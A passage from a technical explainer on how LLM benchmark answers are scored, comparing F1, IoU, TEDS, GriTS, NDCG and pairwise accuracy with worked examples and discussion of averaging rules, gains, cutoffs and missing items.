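$$\text{IoU}=\frac{F_1/2}{1-F_1/2}=\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

F1 and IoU both range from 0 to 1 and rank any two answers to the same question in the same order, but IoU is lower except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. An F1 of 0.5 is an IoU of 0.33, and an F1 of 0.8 is an IoU of 0.67. The gap is widest, at about 0.17, when F1 is near 0.59. A model that scores 60% F1 on one benchmark and 43% IoU on another may therefore be doing equally well on both.

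This agreement can break down once a benchmark averages over several questions. Suppose two models each produce two tables:

| Model | F1 on first table | F1 on second table | Average F1 | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Steady | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The steady model scores higher on F1, and the uneven one scores higher on IoU. IoU equals F1 at 0 and 1 but is lower everywhere in between, so it favours a model with some perfect tables and some worthless ones over a model whose tables are all half right. Someone who needs finished tables may well prefer IoU, while someone who plans to correct the tables by hand may prefer F1.

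*Evaluating Table Structure Recognition* (Kumar and Bhatt, 2022) points out that IoU also has a mathematical advantage. 1 − IoU is a true distance, so going from one set to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. This isn't true of 1 − F1. With the sets {a}, {b} and {a, b}, the first two are a distance of 1 apart under 1 − F1, but each is only 1/3 from the third, so the detour has a length of 2/3. Under 1 − IoU, each half of the detour is 1/2, so its total length is 1, the same as the direct distance. This property matters for clustering similar tables, but hardly at all for marking an answer against a reference.

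### Averaging by table or over all cells

A benchmark can score each table and average the scores, often called a macro average, or it can pool the elements of all the tables and compute one score from the totals, often called a micro average. Pooling removes the disagreement between IoU and F1, because the formula that links them also applies to the totals. But pooling gives large tables far more weight.

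The concert question has 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 cells. If the cells of all tables were pooled into one score, it would count for as much as 26 tables of 100 cells. The spreadsheets that Gauquier and colleagues collected vary even more in size, from 27 cells to more than 1.5 million. The largest of the 737 sheets contains a fifth of all the cells, so Gauquier and colleagues treat each sheet as one observation when they test whether a system can tell headers from data. Ampofo and colleagues average per table for the same reason.

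Per-table averages can hide problems too. For finding table ranges, Gauquier and colleagues report both kinds of average. The figures below are for exactly correct ranges, as a share of the ranges each system predicted:

| System | Average over sheets | Pooled over predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own system | 81.5% | 76.8% |
| SpreadsheetLLM, rebuilt on a small open language model | 82.1% | 68.5% |

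SpreadsheetLLM is slightly ahead on the per-sheet average and well behind on the pooled average. Simple sheets dominate the per-sheet average because 690 of the 737 sheets contain a single table. Gauquier and colleagues attribute the larger drop to SpreadsheetLLM predicting too many tables in complex spreadsheets. Ten false tables in one sheet count as one bad sheet in the per-sheet average but as ten bad predictions in the pooled one. The pooled average is therefore more informative for someone with complicated files, while the per-sheet average better describes performance on a typical file.

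Pooling can also give common labels more weight than rare ones. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) pool all labels when they score structured extraction in *MedBench v4*, a Chinese medical benchmark, and say this balances frequent and infrequent labels. But if a few labels make up most of the data, pooling favors them because they supply most of the counts.

A program can compute F1 for each table and average the results, or it can average precision and recall across tables first and then combine them into a single F1. Ampofo and colleagues' published figures fit the second method, and those of Berkovitch and colleagues fit the first. When GPT-4 wrote whole tables at once, its keys had an average precision of 62.5% and an average recall of 40.6%, which would combine to an F1 of 49.2%. The reported F1 is 43.8%, more than five points lower only because of how it was averaged.

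### Which benchmarks use which score

IoU is mostly used to compare regions. Ding and colleagues use it to score the detection and outlining of objects in medical images, and other answers that consist of regions or sets. They use F1 for structured extraction. Gauquier and colleagues use IoU to decide whether a predicted table range matches a real one.

F1 is the usual score for the contents of tables. Later papers have adopted Wong and colleagues' row and cell scores. *WideSeek-R1* (2026), which trains teams of agents to search in parallel, reports both. *DeepWideSearch* (2025), a benchmark with harder searches for each entity, also reports both and adds a score for the key columns alone.

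The names aren't consistent, though:

| Source | Fully correct rows | Correct row keys | Correct cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Row-level F1 | Not reported | Item-level F1 |
| *DeepWideSearch* | Row-level F1 | Column-F1 | Item-level F1 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Not reported | Row F1 | Cell F1 |
| Ampofo and colleagues | Row EM | Not reported | Cell EM |
| Berkovitch and colleagues | Not reported | Keys F1 | Overall F1 |

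Column-F1 in *DeepWideSearch* is close to Zhong and colleagues' Row F1. Both measure whether the model found the right entities, regardless of what it wrote about them.

Comparing a paper's row and cell scores can show which kind of row score it uses. If the columns match, a score for fully correct rows can't exceed the score for cells, because every cell in a correct row is also correct. Every system that Wong and colleagues test scores lower on rows than on cells. In Zhong and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 82.3% on rows and 42.0% on cells, which is possible only because a row counts whenever its key matches. The 82.3% therefore greatly overstates the share of usable records.

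### Comparing tables as trees and grids

Keys work well when a table lists things with names, but less well for a table printed in a report, which may have merged headers, empty cells and no column that identifies the rows. Researchers who convert images or PDFs into tables therefore often compare the layout as well as the facts.

An older approach lists pairs of neighbouring cells, such as "Tokyo is to the right of Japan", and computes F1 over those pairs. It skips empty cells and misses errors beyond immediate neighbours. In an example from Kumar and Bhatt, the prediction merges two rows into one and loses four empty cells, but recall is still 100% because all the original pairs remain.

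TEDS, short for tree-edit-distance-based similarity, repairs this by treating the table as a tree. The table is the root, the rows are its branches and the cells are the leaves, including empty ones. An algorithm finds the cheapest way to turn one tree into the other. Inserting or deleting a row or cell costs 1, and so does changing how many rows or columns a cell spans. Changing a cell's text costs between 0 and 1, depending on how many characters differ. If $|T|$ is the number of nodes in a tree, then

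$$\text{TEDS}(T_A,T_R)=1-\frac{\text{cost of the edits}}{\max(|T_A|,|T_R|)}$$

A second improvement is that a small spelling mistake now lowers the score only slightly. The country table, without its header, has 13 nodes: the root, three rows and nine cells. Deleting a row removes four nodes, so an answer without Kenya scores 1 − 4/13 = 0.69. Deleting the currency column removes only three nodes and gives 0.77. The tree has nodes for rows but none for columns, so a missing row lowers the score more than a missing column with the same number of cells.

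GriTS, short for grid table similarity, removes that difference by comparing the tables as grids. It looks for the rows and columns to keep from each table so that the two remaining grids have the same shape and are as similar as possible. It then adds up the similarity $f$ of each pair of cells:

$$\text{GriTS}=\frac{2\sum f}{|A|+|R|}$$

where $|A|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of grid cells. One version of $f$ compares the cells' text. Another compares their layout, using the IoU of the rows and columns that each cell spans, so a merged header that covers two columns instead of three gets partial credit. The formula has the same form as F1, but it pairs cells by their place in the grid and doesn't need a key.

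The next table compares these scores on the country example, assuming that different cells have no text in common. It uses the version of GriTS that compares text.

| Answer | Cell IoU | Row IoU | TEDS | GriTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All currencies wrong | 0.50 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Kenya row missing | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Currency column missing | 0.67 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| All correct, Kenya row moved to the top | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

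TEDS ranks the table with three false currencies above the one that leaves out Kenya, while the other three scores do the reverse. TEDS counts a wrong value as one edit, whereas IoU counts it as one missing fact and one invented fact. TEDS is therefore a poor choice if false statements are the main worry.

The last row shows the largest difference. Moving a row changes none of the facts, but repairing the tree takes many edits. That penalty makes sense for reproducing a printed page, where the order is part of the original. For a table assembled from web searches, it would be mostly arbitrary unless the question asked for a particular order.

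Kumar and Bhatt used four metrics to score one real prediction, a table of patient data in which the text recognition software had misread every "±" as "+" and left every "NA" cell empty. The table scored 13.7 out of 100 on F1 over neighbouring cells with identical text, 59.8 on a version that matches cells by the IoU of their boxes and ignores the text, and 71.6 on TEDS. It scored 80.6 on their own variant of TEDS, which replaces the text comparison with the IoU of the cells' boxes.

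They consider 80.6 the most representative score because they want to test whether a system recovers a table's structure, and reading the characters is a separate task. That score is too high for someone who wants the data, because "NA" in a patient group's disease duration is a different entry from a blank, and "48 + 16" doesn't mean "48 ± 16".

Soric and colleagues measure how well a system finds tables and how well it reads them separately, then combine the two measures. A system gets no credit for a table unless its predicted box passes the IoU threshold. If the box passes, the credit is proportional to the system's TEDS or GriTS score for that table. On a set of scientific-paper pages, most of which contain no table, Table Transformer scored 0.86 for finding the tables. Its score was 0.73 when GriTS was used to credit layout. When the text in the cells was credited, it scored 0.56 under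 GriTS and 0.52 under TEDS.

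## NDCG: credit putting the most relevant items first

IoU counts every correct element equally, wherever it appears in the answer. That suits a table, but someone reading a ranked list usually starts at the top and may stop after a few items. A bad first result is therefore worse for them than a bad twentieth one, which they may never reach. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) accounts for this by giving each item a value and reducing that value the further down the list the item appears.

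Information retrieval researchers Kalervo Järvelin and Jaana Kekäläinen set out NDCG in a 2002 paper, and the measure became one of the most popular ways to evaluate web search. In *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013), Wang, Wang and colleagues name two advantages it has over many other measures. NDCG allows degrees of relevance, while most traditional measures only separate relevant from irrelevant documents, and it gives the top positions more weight.

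### From gains to a score

The value of an item is its gain. Let $g_i$ be the gain of the item that the answer puts in position $i$. The discounted cumulative gain over the first $k$ positions is

$$\text{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

The logarithm multiplies the first item's gain by 1, the second's by 0.63, and the next three by 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. By the tenth position the multiplier is 0.29. The ideal DCG is the DCG of the best possible list, with the highest gains first, and

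$$\text{NDCG@}k=\frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{ideal DCG@}k}$$

The multipliers can be read as the share of readers who look at each position. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023) derive DCG from this reading in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*. If the chance that someone views an item depends only on its position, and the item's worth to them doesn't depend on its neighbours, then DCG estimates the total value a reader gets from the list. Under this reading, the logarithm implies that 63% of readers see the second item and 29% see the tenth. Jeunen and colleagues doubt that real readers follow this curve. The logarithmic curve is mostly a convention, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody had a sound theoretical argument for it before their work.

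In the running example, the gains are 5 for P, 4 for Q, 3 for R, 2 for S and 1 for T. With $k=5$, the ideal DCG is

$$5+4(0.63)+3(0.50)+2(0.43)+1(0.39)=10.27$$

The short answer "P, Q" has a DCG of 7.52 and scores 0.73. The swapped answer, which puts Q before P, has a DCG of 9.90 and scores 0.96. Swapping S and T at the bottom instead would give a score of 0.996. Both mistakes exchange two neighbours whose gains differ by 1, but the one at the top lowers the score about eight times as much. Both would lower pairwise accuracy by the same amount.

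The padded answer scores 1.00 because its five wrong items come after the cutoff. It would still score 1.00 with a longer cutoff such as $k=10$, because the wrong items each have a gain of 0 and don't push any correct item down. Adding guesses to the end of a list therefore never lowers the score, a weakness that SubEM shares. NDCG does at least penalise wrong items placed early. A single wrong item ahead of P, Q, R, S and T lowers the score at $k=5$ to 0.70.

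### How much more the best item is worth

The example uses linear gains, where each item's gain is its relevance grade. A common alternative is the exponential gain $2^{\text{rel}}-1$, where rel is the grade. Grades of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 then become gains of 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, so P alone has a larger gain than the other four items combined. A third option is binary gains, which are 1 for every relevant item and 0 for everything else.

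| Answer | Linear gains | Exponential gains | Binary gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Swapped | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Padded | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All five items in reverse order | 0.72 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

The swapped answer scores well above the short one with linear gains but slightly below it with exponential gains, where placing P second lowers the score more than leaving out R, S and T. This makes sense if the reader wants one excellent result, as in many web searches, but very little sense if the task was to list five things.

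Swapping two items that share a grade doesn't change NDCG. With binary gains, the order among relevant items therefore has no effect. On HELMET's passage-ranking task, for instance, a model can rearrange the passages labelled "perfect" among themselves without changing its score.

The label "NDCG@10" doesn't specify which gains a paper used, and software libraries have no standard choice. PyTorch's *NDCG*, an implementation for recommender systems, lets users choose the gain function and defaults to "exp_rank". Two people who score the same rankings can get different results because their libraries have different defaults.

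### What a bad order still earns

The reversed list in the table is in the worst possible order, yet it scores 0.72 under linear gains, almost as much as the short answer. The discount factor falls slowly with rank, so P still contributes 39% of its gain in fifth place.

This matters when a question supplies the items and asks only for their order. Every complete answer to the running example then scores between 0.72 and 1.00. A random order averages 0.86, since each position holds an item with an average gain of 3:

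$$\frac{3\,(1+0.63+0.50+0.43+0.39)}{10.27}=0.86$$

A model could get an NDCG of 0.86 on such a task by ordering the items at random. A somewhat longer list doesn't help much. With ten items and gains of 10 down to 1, a random order still averages 0.83, and the reversed order scores 0.67. Exponential gains help more, lowering the random average for five items to 0.74.

A random order scores much lower when most candidates are irrelevant. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives models 30 short videos, of which exactly one counts as relevant because the user engaged with it. The ideal DCG is then 1, and NDCG@5 is the multiplier for that video's position, or 0 if it isn't in the top five. The multipliers for the top five positions add up to 2.95, so a random order averages 2.95/30, or about 0.10. With 10 candidates it would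 average 0.29, and with 100 about 0.03.

An NDCG of 0.5 would be excellent on the video task, but even the worst complete ordering of the five items scores above 0.5. A later section covers whether correcting for chance can make such scores comparable.

### Cutoffs, missing items and strange identifiers

The cutoff $k$ can change which answer scores higher. With linear gains, the short answer scores 1.00 and the swapped one 0.80 at $k=1$, 1.00 and 0.95 at $k=2$, and 0.73 and 0.96 at $k=5$. A low cutoff also lowers the score of the worst list, which no longer gets credit for the good items near its end. The reversed list scores 0.72 at $k=5$ and 0.30 at $k=2$.

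Missing items normally earn no credit, so the score depends heavily on which ones a model leaves out. Omitting T lowers the score about as much as swapping P and Q, to 0.96 in both cases, while omitting P and moving everything else up lowers it to 0.71. When the candidates are known in advance, however, the scoring code could add the missing ones to the end of a partial ranking. Adding R, S and T in random order to the two-item answer would raise its average score from 0.73 to 0.99 and hide the fact that the model stopped early.

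Unlike traditional search engines, language models also produce identifiers that aren't in the collection. Suppose a model writes "X, P, Q, R, S, T" and X doesn't exist. The score is 0.70 if the program leaves X in place with a gain of 0, and 1.00 if it deletes X before scoring. Deleting X seems too generous if a person would see the list as the model wrote it, but reasonable if other software would filter out X before anyone saw it.

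Repeated identifiers can distort the score more. If a program looks up each line's gain without checking for duplicates, "P, P, P, P, P" would score 1.44, although the maximum should be 1. Tang and colleagues avoid this by requiring ten distinct candidate numbers. An output that is still invalid after a second extraction attempt scores 0 and is included in the average.

X might also be a real document with no label, since annotators can't read every document for every query in a large collection. If unlabelled documents get a gain of 0, a model that ranks an excellent one first drops to 0.70, just as if it had made the document up. Deleting unlabelled documents before scoring removes that penalty, but then a model can put any number of irrelevant unlabelled documents at the top without lowering its score.

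Tang and colleagues deal with part of this problem by excluding from the data any other video the user engaged with, so that it can't count as a wrong answer. They also acknowledge that the score can't measure whether the other 29 videos are in a sensible order, because no log records that order.

A program also needs a rule for queries with no relevant items, because their ideal DCG is 0 and the formula would divide by it. The program can skip these queries, score them 0 or score them 1, and the choice affects the benchmark average.

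### Using NDCG to score a sort

LongBench Pro uses NDCG for questions that require listing items in a stated order, such as the reviews with at least 50 votes from fewest to most votes, or the articles in one category from least to most popular.

Chen and colleagues name the metric without defining the gains or $k$. The dataset doesn't settle the question either, because Chen and colleagues store each reference answer as a plain list with no relevance grades. The scoring program must therefore create the gains by some rule, and neither the paper nor the dataset's description gives that rule. The score depends heavily on it. Suppose four reviews qualify, with 50, 60, 80 and 200 votes:

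| Where the gains come from | Correct answer (ascending) | Same reviews in descending order |
|---|---|---|
| The same gain for every review | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Place in the reference list (4, 3, 2, 1) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Number of votes | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Using the number of votes as the gains would reward the wrong order, so it's an unlikely choice. Equal gains would ignore the part of the question that asks for sorting. Gains based on place in the list are the most sensible of the three, but they still give three quarters of the marks to a list in reverse order.

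The usual argument for the discount is also weak here. The review with 50 votes comes first because the question asked for ascending order, and it is no more useful than the review with 200. If a reader needs the whole sorted list, it's hard to see why a mistake among the least popular reviews should lower the score the most.

The sort direction can change how much the same error lowers the score. If a model wrongly includes a review with 49 votes, that review goes to the front of an ascending list and pushes every correct item down. In the running example, a wrong item in that position lowered the score to 0.70. In a descending list, the same review goes at the end and doesn't lower the score.

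Some of the gap that Chen and colleagues report between retrieval and aggregation could come from the metrics. They report average scores above 80 on retrieval and on reconstructing sequences, against 57.72 on aggregation, and conclude that models are much better at locating information than at combining it. That may well be true, but if the NDCG gains follow the reference order, a model that finds the right five items and shuffles them scores 86 on average. One of the three aggregation tasks is also a sort, but it is scored by pairwise accuracy, which gives a shuffled list only 50 on average.

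### What happens on very long lists

Wang and colleagues proved that NDCG approaches 1 as the number of items grows, whatever the ranking method, if the score covers the whole list and uses the logarithmic discount. This looks damaging for NDCG because even a random order scores close to 1 when the list is long enough.

The reason is easiest to see with binary gains. Suppose a share $p$ of $n$ items is relevant. When $m$ is large, the first $m$ multipliers add up to roughly a constant times $m/\log m$. An ideal list puts its $pn$ relevant items first, while a random list spreads them evenly over all $n$ positions, so

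$$\text{NDCG of a random order}\approx\frac{p\,n/\log n}{p\,n/\log(pn)}=\frac{\log(pn)}{\log n}=1-\frac{\log(1/p)}{\log n}$$

The last fraction shrinks to 0 as $n$ grows. Almost all positions in a huge list are far down, where the multipliers are nearly equal, so it hardly matters which of them the relevant items occupy. But the convergence is very slow. If a tenth of the items are relevant, a random order scores about 0.59 on a thousand items, 0.82 on a million and 0.88 on a billion, calculated by adding up the actual multipliers.

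Wang and colleagues answer their own objection by proving that, under mild conditions, the order of the scores is stable even when the scores are close together. For any two substantially different ranking methods, the same one almost certainly scores higher on all sufficiently large datasets. The metric can therefore still show which of two systems is better, which is what people usually want from it.

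Another test used 40 popular search queries, each with 5,000 documents graded by how often people had clicked on them. Two trained ranking methods and a random one had very similar NDCG scores that seemed to approach the same limit, but the differences between them were clear on an enlarged scale.

A steeper discount can make NDCG worse at comparing methods. If the multipliers fall substantially faster than $1/i$, the first few positions determine nearly all of the score, and the score keeps fluctuating however many items there are. When Wang and colleagues halved the multiplier at each position, the random method scored about as well as the trained ones.

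A fixed cutoff has the same defect in theory, because it also limits the score to a few positions. Wang and colleagues suggest letting $k$ grow with the list, for example by always scoring the top fifth. The language-model tests described here use a fixed $k$ of 5 or 10. This is probably less of a problem than the theorem implies. The theorem is about a single list that keeps growing, while a benchmark averages over many short lists, so much of the random variation in their scores cancels out.

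### When normalising reverses the result

Dividing by the ideal DCG puts every query on the same scale. Jeunen and colleagues show that it can also change which system scores higher. In their example, one system recommends only item A to each of two users, and the other recommends only item B. User 1 gets a value of 1 from A and nothing from B, while user 2 gets 1 from A and 2.5 from B.

| System | DCG, user 1 | DCG, user 2 | Average DCG | NDCG, user 1 | NDCG, user 2 | Average NDCG |
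|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Always B | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

For each user separately, DCG and NDCG agree on the better system, as they always do, because normalising divides both systems' scores by the same number. Once averaged, they disagree. (The paper prints NDCG averages of 0.64 and 0.36, apparently because it divides user 2's values by their sum, 3.5, instead of by the best achievable value, 2.5. The reversal is there either way.)

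Jeunen and colleagues favor DCG over NDCG for recommender systems, where the gains can represent likes or revenue and the platform wants to predict their total. They tested both measures in a week-long live experiment with over 40 million users of a short-video platform, comparing each day's offline score with what users did. For explicit reactions such as likes on the main feed, their preferred version of DCG had a correlation of 0.98 with the live results under the existing ranking system, while NDCG had a correlation of −0.91.

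The negative figure is weaker evidence against NDCG than it looks, because it comes from at most seven daily points and compares days rather than systems. Jeunen and colleagues explain it by the mix of sessions. A long session with 10 liked videos among 1,000 adds a lot to DCG, but its NDCG is lower than that of a session with one liked video out of two, because its ranking is further from ideal. They say this doesn't make NDCG useless. When they tested whether a new system had improved on the old one, both measures matched the direction of the live results, though DCG could be better at detecting significant improvements.

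There's also a good argument for normalising when the gains are only labels. In a benchmark, a query with thirty relevant passages can dominate an average of raw DCG, even though it isn't ten times as important as a query with three. NDCG gives each query the same weight. Jeunen and colleagues accept that normalising limits the influence of outliers, but would rather choose a better target first and then derive a metric for it.

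Dividing the total DCG over all queries by the total ideal DCG ranks systems in the same order as DCG, on a scale that ends at 1. In the example, this gives 2/3.5 = 0.57 for A and 2.5/3.5 = 0.71 for B. Like the pooled averages for tables, this method gives more weight to queries with more to find. Jeunen and colleagues mention it but advise against it, because nobody knows the ideal list when the only evidence is a log of past clicks. This is less of a problem for benchmarks with human labels.

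The dispute doesn't matter if every query has the same ideal DCG, because normalising then only rescales the average. This is true of Tang and colleagues' test, where each user has one relevant video, and would be true of a benchmark where every question had five items with gains of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

### Re-ranking by language models

Many search and recommendation systems use a fast method to pick candidates, then a slower one to put them in order. Language models can do this last step, called re-ranking, and HELMET's passage-ranking task scores them on it with NDCG@10.

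Tang and colleagues test whether a model can re-rank videos when it sees them only as short codes, without titles or descriptions. Each of the 400 test users has a history of 64 videos and the 30 candidates described above. The codes make the prompts about 20 times shorter. These are the results before the researchers trained anything, including general-purpose models that read descriptions:

| Model | Input | NDCG@5 | Input order copied |
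|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | None | 0.105 | – |
| OpenOneRec, 1.7 billion parameters | Codes | 0.114 | 42.3% |
| OpenOneRec, 8 billion parameters | Codes | 0.168 | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Text | 0.210 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Text | 0.247 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Text | 0.256 | 0% |

The last column counts rankings that just repeat the first ten candidates in the order shown. Because the candidates are shuffled, such a copy is a random ranking and scores about 0.10 on average, even though the model made no decision. The NDCG score doesn't show whether a ranking is a copy or a real but useless attempt, so Tang and colleagues count copies separately.

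Training removed most of these failures. The best result came from the larger OpenOneRec model after reinforcement learning with a graded ranking reward, which gives more credit the higher the relevant video appears. This model used only codes but matched the general-purpose models that read text. In a direct comparison, it also beat a version trained with a reward of 1 for putting the relevant video first and 0 otherwise.

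A likely reason is that first place is rare. If a model ranked 30 candidates at random and made eight attempts, all eight would miss first place 76% of the time, and it would learn nothing from those groups. All eight would miss the top five only 23% of the time, so a reward that gave some credit for any of those five places would provide a signal much more often. Tang and colleagues also cite REARANK, a 2025 system for re-ranking documents that was trained with NDCG itself as the reward.

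The high floor for pure ordering tasks matters less in training than in a benchmark. GRPO, the training method introduced with SubEM, rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, so two attempts that score 0.96 and 1.00 get the same weights as two that score 0 and 1. This removes the floor, but a trivial slip can then count as much as a complete failure.

In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) use NDCG as one of nine rewards for training models on long inputs. They argue that exact match would discard the information in a partly correct ranking. To keep any one kind of task from dominating, they replace GRPO's per-question standard deviation with one calculated over all questions of the same type, so small reward differences on an easy question are no longer magnified.

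For a given average, a reward that can only be 0 or 1, such as exact match, varies as much as any reward on that scale can. NDCG on a five-item sort ranges only from 0.72 to 1.00, so it varies far less. Without some rescaling, NDCG would therefore be more likely to have too little influence on training than to dominate it, despite the concern that graded rewards vary more than exact match.

Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on six long-input benchmarks from 53.0 to 62.2, but this is weak evidence about the NDCG reward in particular, because only 120 of the dataset's 22,965 examples use it. The smaller model trained on a random 8,000 examples, which would include about 42 that use it.

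All 120 come from LongBench Pro's ranking tasks, and that benchmark has 120 NDCG questions in total. LongBench Pro isn't one of the six benchmarks in Lv and colleagues' average, so the overlap doesn't affect the 62.2. But anyone who trains a model on their public dataset and then reports its NDCG scores on LongBench Pro will probably be testing it on questions it was trained on.

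## Pairwise accuracy: credit every pair in the right order

NDCG gives extra weight to the top of a list because a reader may stop early. That reason doesn't apply when the task is to put a shuffled story back in order. One sample question from Chen and colleagues gives the model nine parts of a text in the wrong order and asks for the correct sequence. The first part matters no more than the last, because the story only makes sense with every part in place. On this view, an ordering is a set of claims, such as "the fire came before the trial", and each should count equally.

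Pairwise accuracy checks these claims one by one. A list of $n$ items contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and the score is the share of pairs that the answer puts in the same relative order as the reference:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy}=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five items make 10 pairs, and nine items make 36. In the running example, where the reference is P, Q, R, S, T, the answer "Q, P, R, S, T" gets one of the 10 pairs wrong and scores 0.9.

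### The link to Kendall's tau

The statistician Maurice Kendall published a closely related measure in 1938. If $C$ is the number of pairs in the right order and $D$ the number in the wrong order, Kendall's tau is

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

It runs from −1 for a reversed list to 1 for a perfect one. Without ties, every pair is either right or wrong, so $D$ is the total minus $C$, and

$$\text{pairwise accuracy}=\frac{\tau+1}{2}$$

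The two measures therefore contain the same information on different scales. A tau of 0.6 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 0.8, and a tau of 0 corresponds to 0.5.

By 2006, language researchers were already using tau to score information ordering, the task of choosing the order of sentences or facts in a generated text. In a paper that year, Mirella Lapata tested tau against human readers and found that it correlated reliably with their ratings of the texts and their reading times. This is decent evidence that counting pairs captures something readers notice, at least for short texts.

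The number of wrong pairs equals the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring items that would turn the answer into the reference. For five items, a pairwise accuracy of 0.9 means one swap, and 0.6 means four.

### What different mistakes cost

Swapping two neighbours in a list of five items lowers the score by 0.1, wherever the swap happens. Under NDCG, with the gains used earlier, a swap at the top lowers the score about eight times as much as one at the bottom. Moving the first item to the end lowers pairwise accuracy by 0.4, because that item is now in the wrong order relative to all four others. A complete reversal scores 0.

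A random order averages 0.5 at any length, since each pair is equally likely to come out either way. This makes the score easier to interpret than NDCG, whose random average depends on the gains and the number of items. The spread around 0.5 narrows as the list gets longer. A random order scores 0.8 or more about 12% of the time with five items and about 1% of the time with nine.

A model needs as much information to reverse a list perfectly as to sort it, so a score of 0 doesn't show that it lacks that information. On LongBench Pro's word-frequency task, a model that counts every word correctly but sorts the words in the wrong direction scores 0, while a model that guesses scores 0.5 on average. Anyone using the task to test whether a model can count should therefore check for scores well below 0.5 before concluding that it can't.

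Counting every pair equally can give a high score to a model with only a rough sense of the order, because most pairs in a long list are far apart and often easy. Suppose a model can tell which three of the nine story parts belong to the beginning, which three to the middle and which three to the end, but guesses the order within each third. It gets all 27 pairs between different thirds right and, on average, half of the other nine. Its average score is 31.5/36, or 0.875, though it would produce the exact order only about once in 216 attempts. The average of more than 80 that models get on the sequencing tasks in LongBench Pro could therefore come from a fairly rough sense of the plot.

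The score also doesn't depend on how much two items differ. Swapping neighbouring words that appear 500 and 499 times lowers the score as much as swapping neighbours that appear 900 and 12 times. This seems right for a timeline, because an event either came earlier or it didn't. It's more questionable for a ranking by number, where a metric that used the counts themselves would penalize the near miss less.

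Finally, one misunderstanding can put many pairs in the wrong order. If a model mistakes a flashback for the present and writes "R, S, T, P, Q", the order within each block is right and only the order of the two blocks is wrong. But six of the ten pairs are wrong, so the score is 0.4, which is worse than a random order gets on average.

### Which pairs count when items are missing

The formula assumes that the answer contains every item. Language models often leave some out, especially when they have to find the items as well as sort them. The scoring program then needs a rule for pairs it can't check, and that rule can affect the score more than any other part of the metric.

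One rule counts only the pairs whose two items both appear in the answer. The short answer "P, Q" has one such pair, in the right order, so it scores 1.0. The other rule divides by all the pairs in the reference, so a missing pair counts as wrong. Under this rule, the same answer has one correct pair out of ten and scores 0.1.

*SGR-Bench* uses the shared-pairs rule for its tables. The program matches the answer's rows to the reference's by their row keys and keeps the set $S$ of keys that appear in both. It then computes

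$$\text{order accuracy}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\text{pairs from }S\text{ in the right order}}{|S|(|S|-1)/2} & \text{if }|S|\ge 2\\[2ex] 0 & \text{if }|S|<2\end{cases}$$

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the keys, so false values in a row's other columns don't affect it. That makes sense for a score meant to isolate order, and the benchmark also reports row-level and item-level F1. But a model can score well on order and still produce a poor table. GPT-5.5, for example, gets about 90% on order and 43% on row-level F1.

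The paper calls the score of 0 for fewer than two shared rows a conservative convention, since there is no order to evaluate. This rule stops a model from getting credit for a single row, but it also gives the same score to finding one row and to finding every row but listing them backwards. Suppose one system finds at least two rows on 60% of tasks and always sorts them perfectly, while another finds every row on every task but gets only 60% of the pairs right. Both average 60%, so the average doesn't show whether a system has trouble finding rows or sorting them.

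Short tables make this more likely. The reference tables have between 2 and 44 rows, with a median of 4. The 44-row table has 946 pairs, but a four-row table has six. If a model misses two of the four rows, one pair is left, and its score can only be 0 or 1. If it misses either row of a two-row table, it scores 0.

Leaving out an uncertain item scores better than guessing its position under the shared-pairs rule, but worse under the all-pairs rule. Suppose a model can order P, Q, S and T correctly but can't place R. Putting R in a random position scores 0.88 on average under either rule. Leaving R out scores 1.0 under the shared-pairs rule but only 0.6 under the all-pairs rule, because R belongs to four of the ten pairs.

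The all-pairs rule is harsh on incomplete answers. If an answer has $m$ of the $n$ items in perfect order, its score is

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

which is roughly the square of the share it found. An answer with half of a long list gets about a quarter of the marks. On the running example, the short answer has 40% of the items and 10% of the pairs. This seems too severe if the benchmark also reports F1, because the model then pays for the same omission twice.

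Chen and colleagues describe their metric as pairwise accuracy "based on rank consistency", which fits either rule. The choice of rule should matter less for their questions than for web searches, because the prompt supplies the items and the model only has to reorder them. It can still matter when a model skips an item. An answer with eight of the nine story parts in perfect order scores 1.0 on shared pairs and 28/36, or 0.78, on all pairs.

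The choice of which pairs to count matters more in training. Lv and colleagues use a pairwise reward for 180 of their training examples, all from the ordering and word-frequency tasks in LongBench Pro. With nine parts to order, the reward can take 37 different values, so like NDCG it can separate attempts that would all earn 0 under exact match. But if the reward counted only shared pairs, a model could most easily get full marks by listing just the two items whose order is most obvious. Counting all reference pairs prevents this.

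### Treating missing items as last

Ronald Fagin, Ravi Kumar and D. Sivakumar offered another solution in their 2003 work on comparing top-$k$ lists, such as the first ten results from two search engines. They treat each list as the visible start of a longer ranking. An item that isn't in a list must then come somewhere after the items that are. This settles some pairs that pairwise accuracy can't check:

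- If one list contains both items and the other contains only one of them, the missing item counts as the lower of the two. The lists disagree if this contradicts the order in the complete pair.
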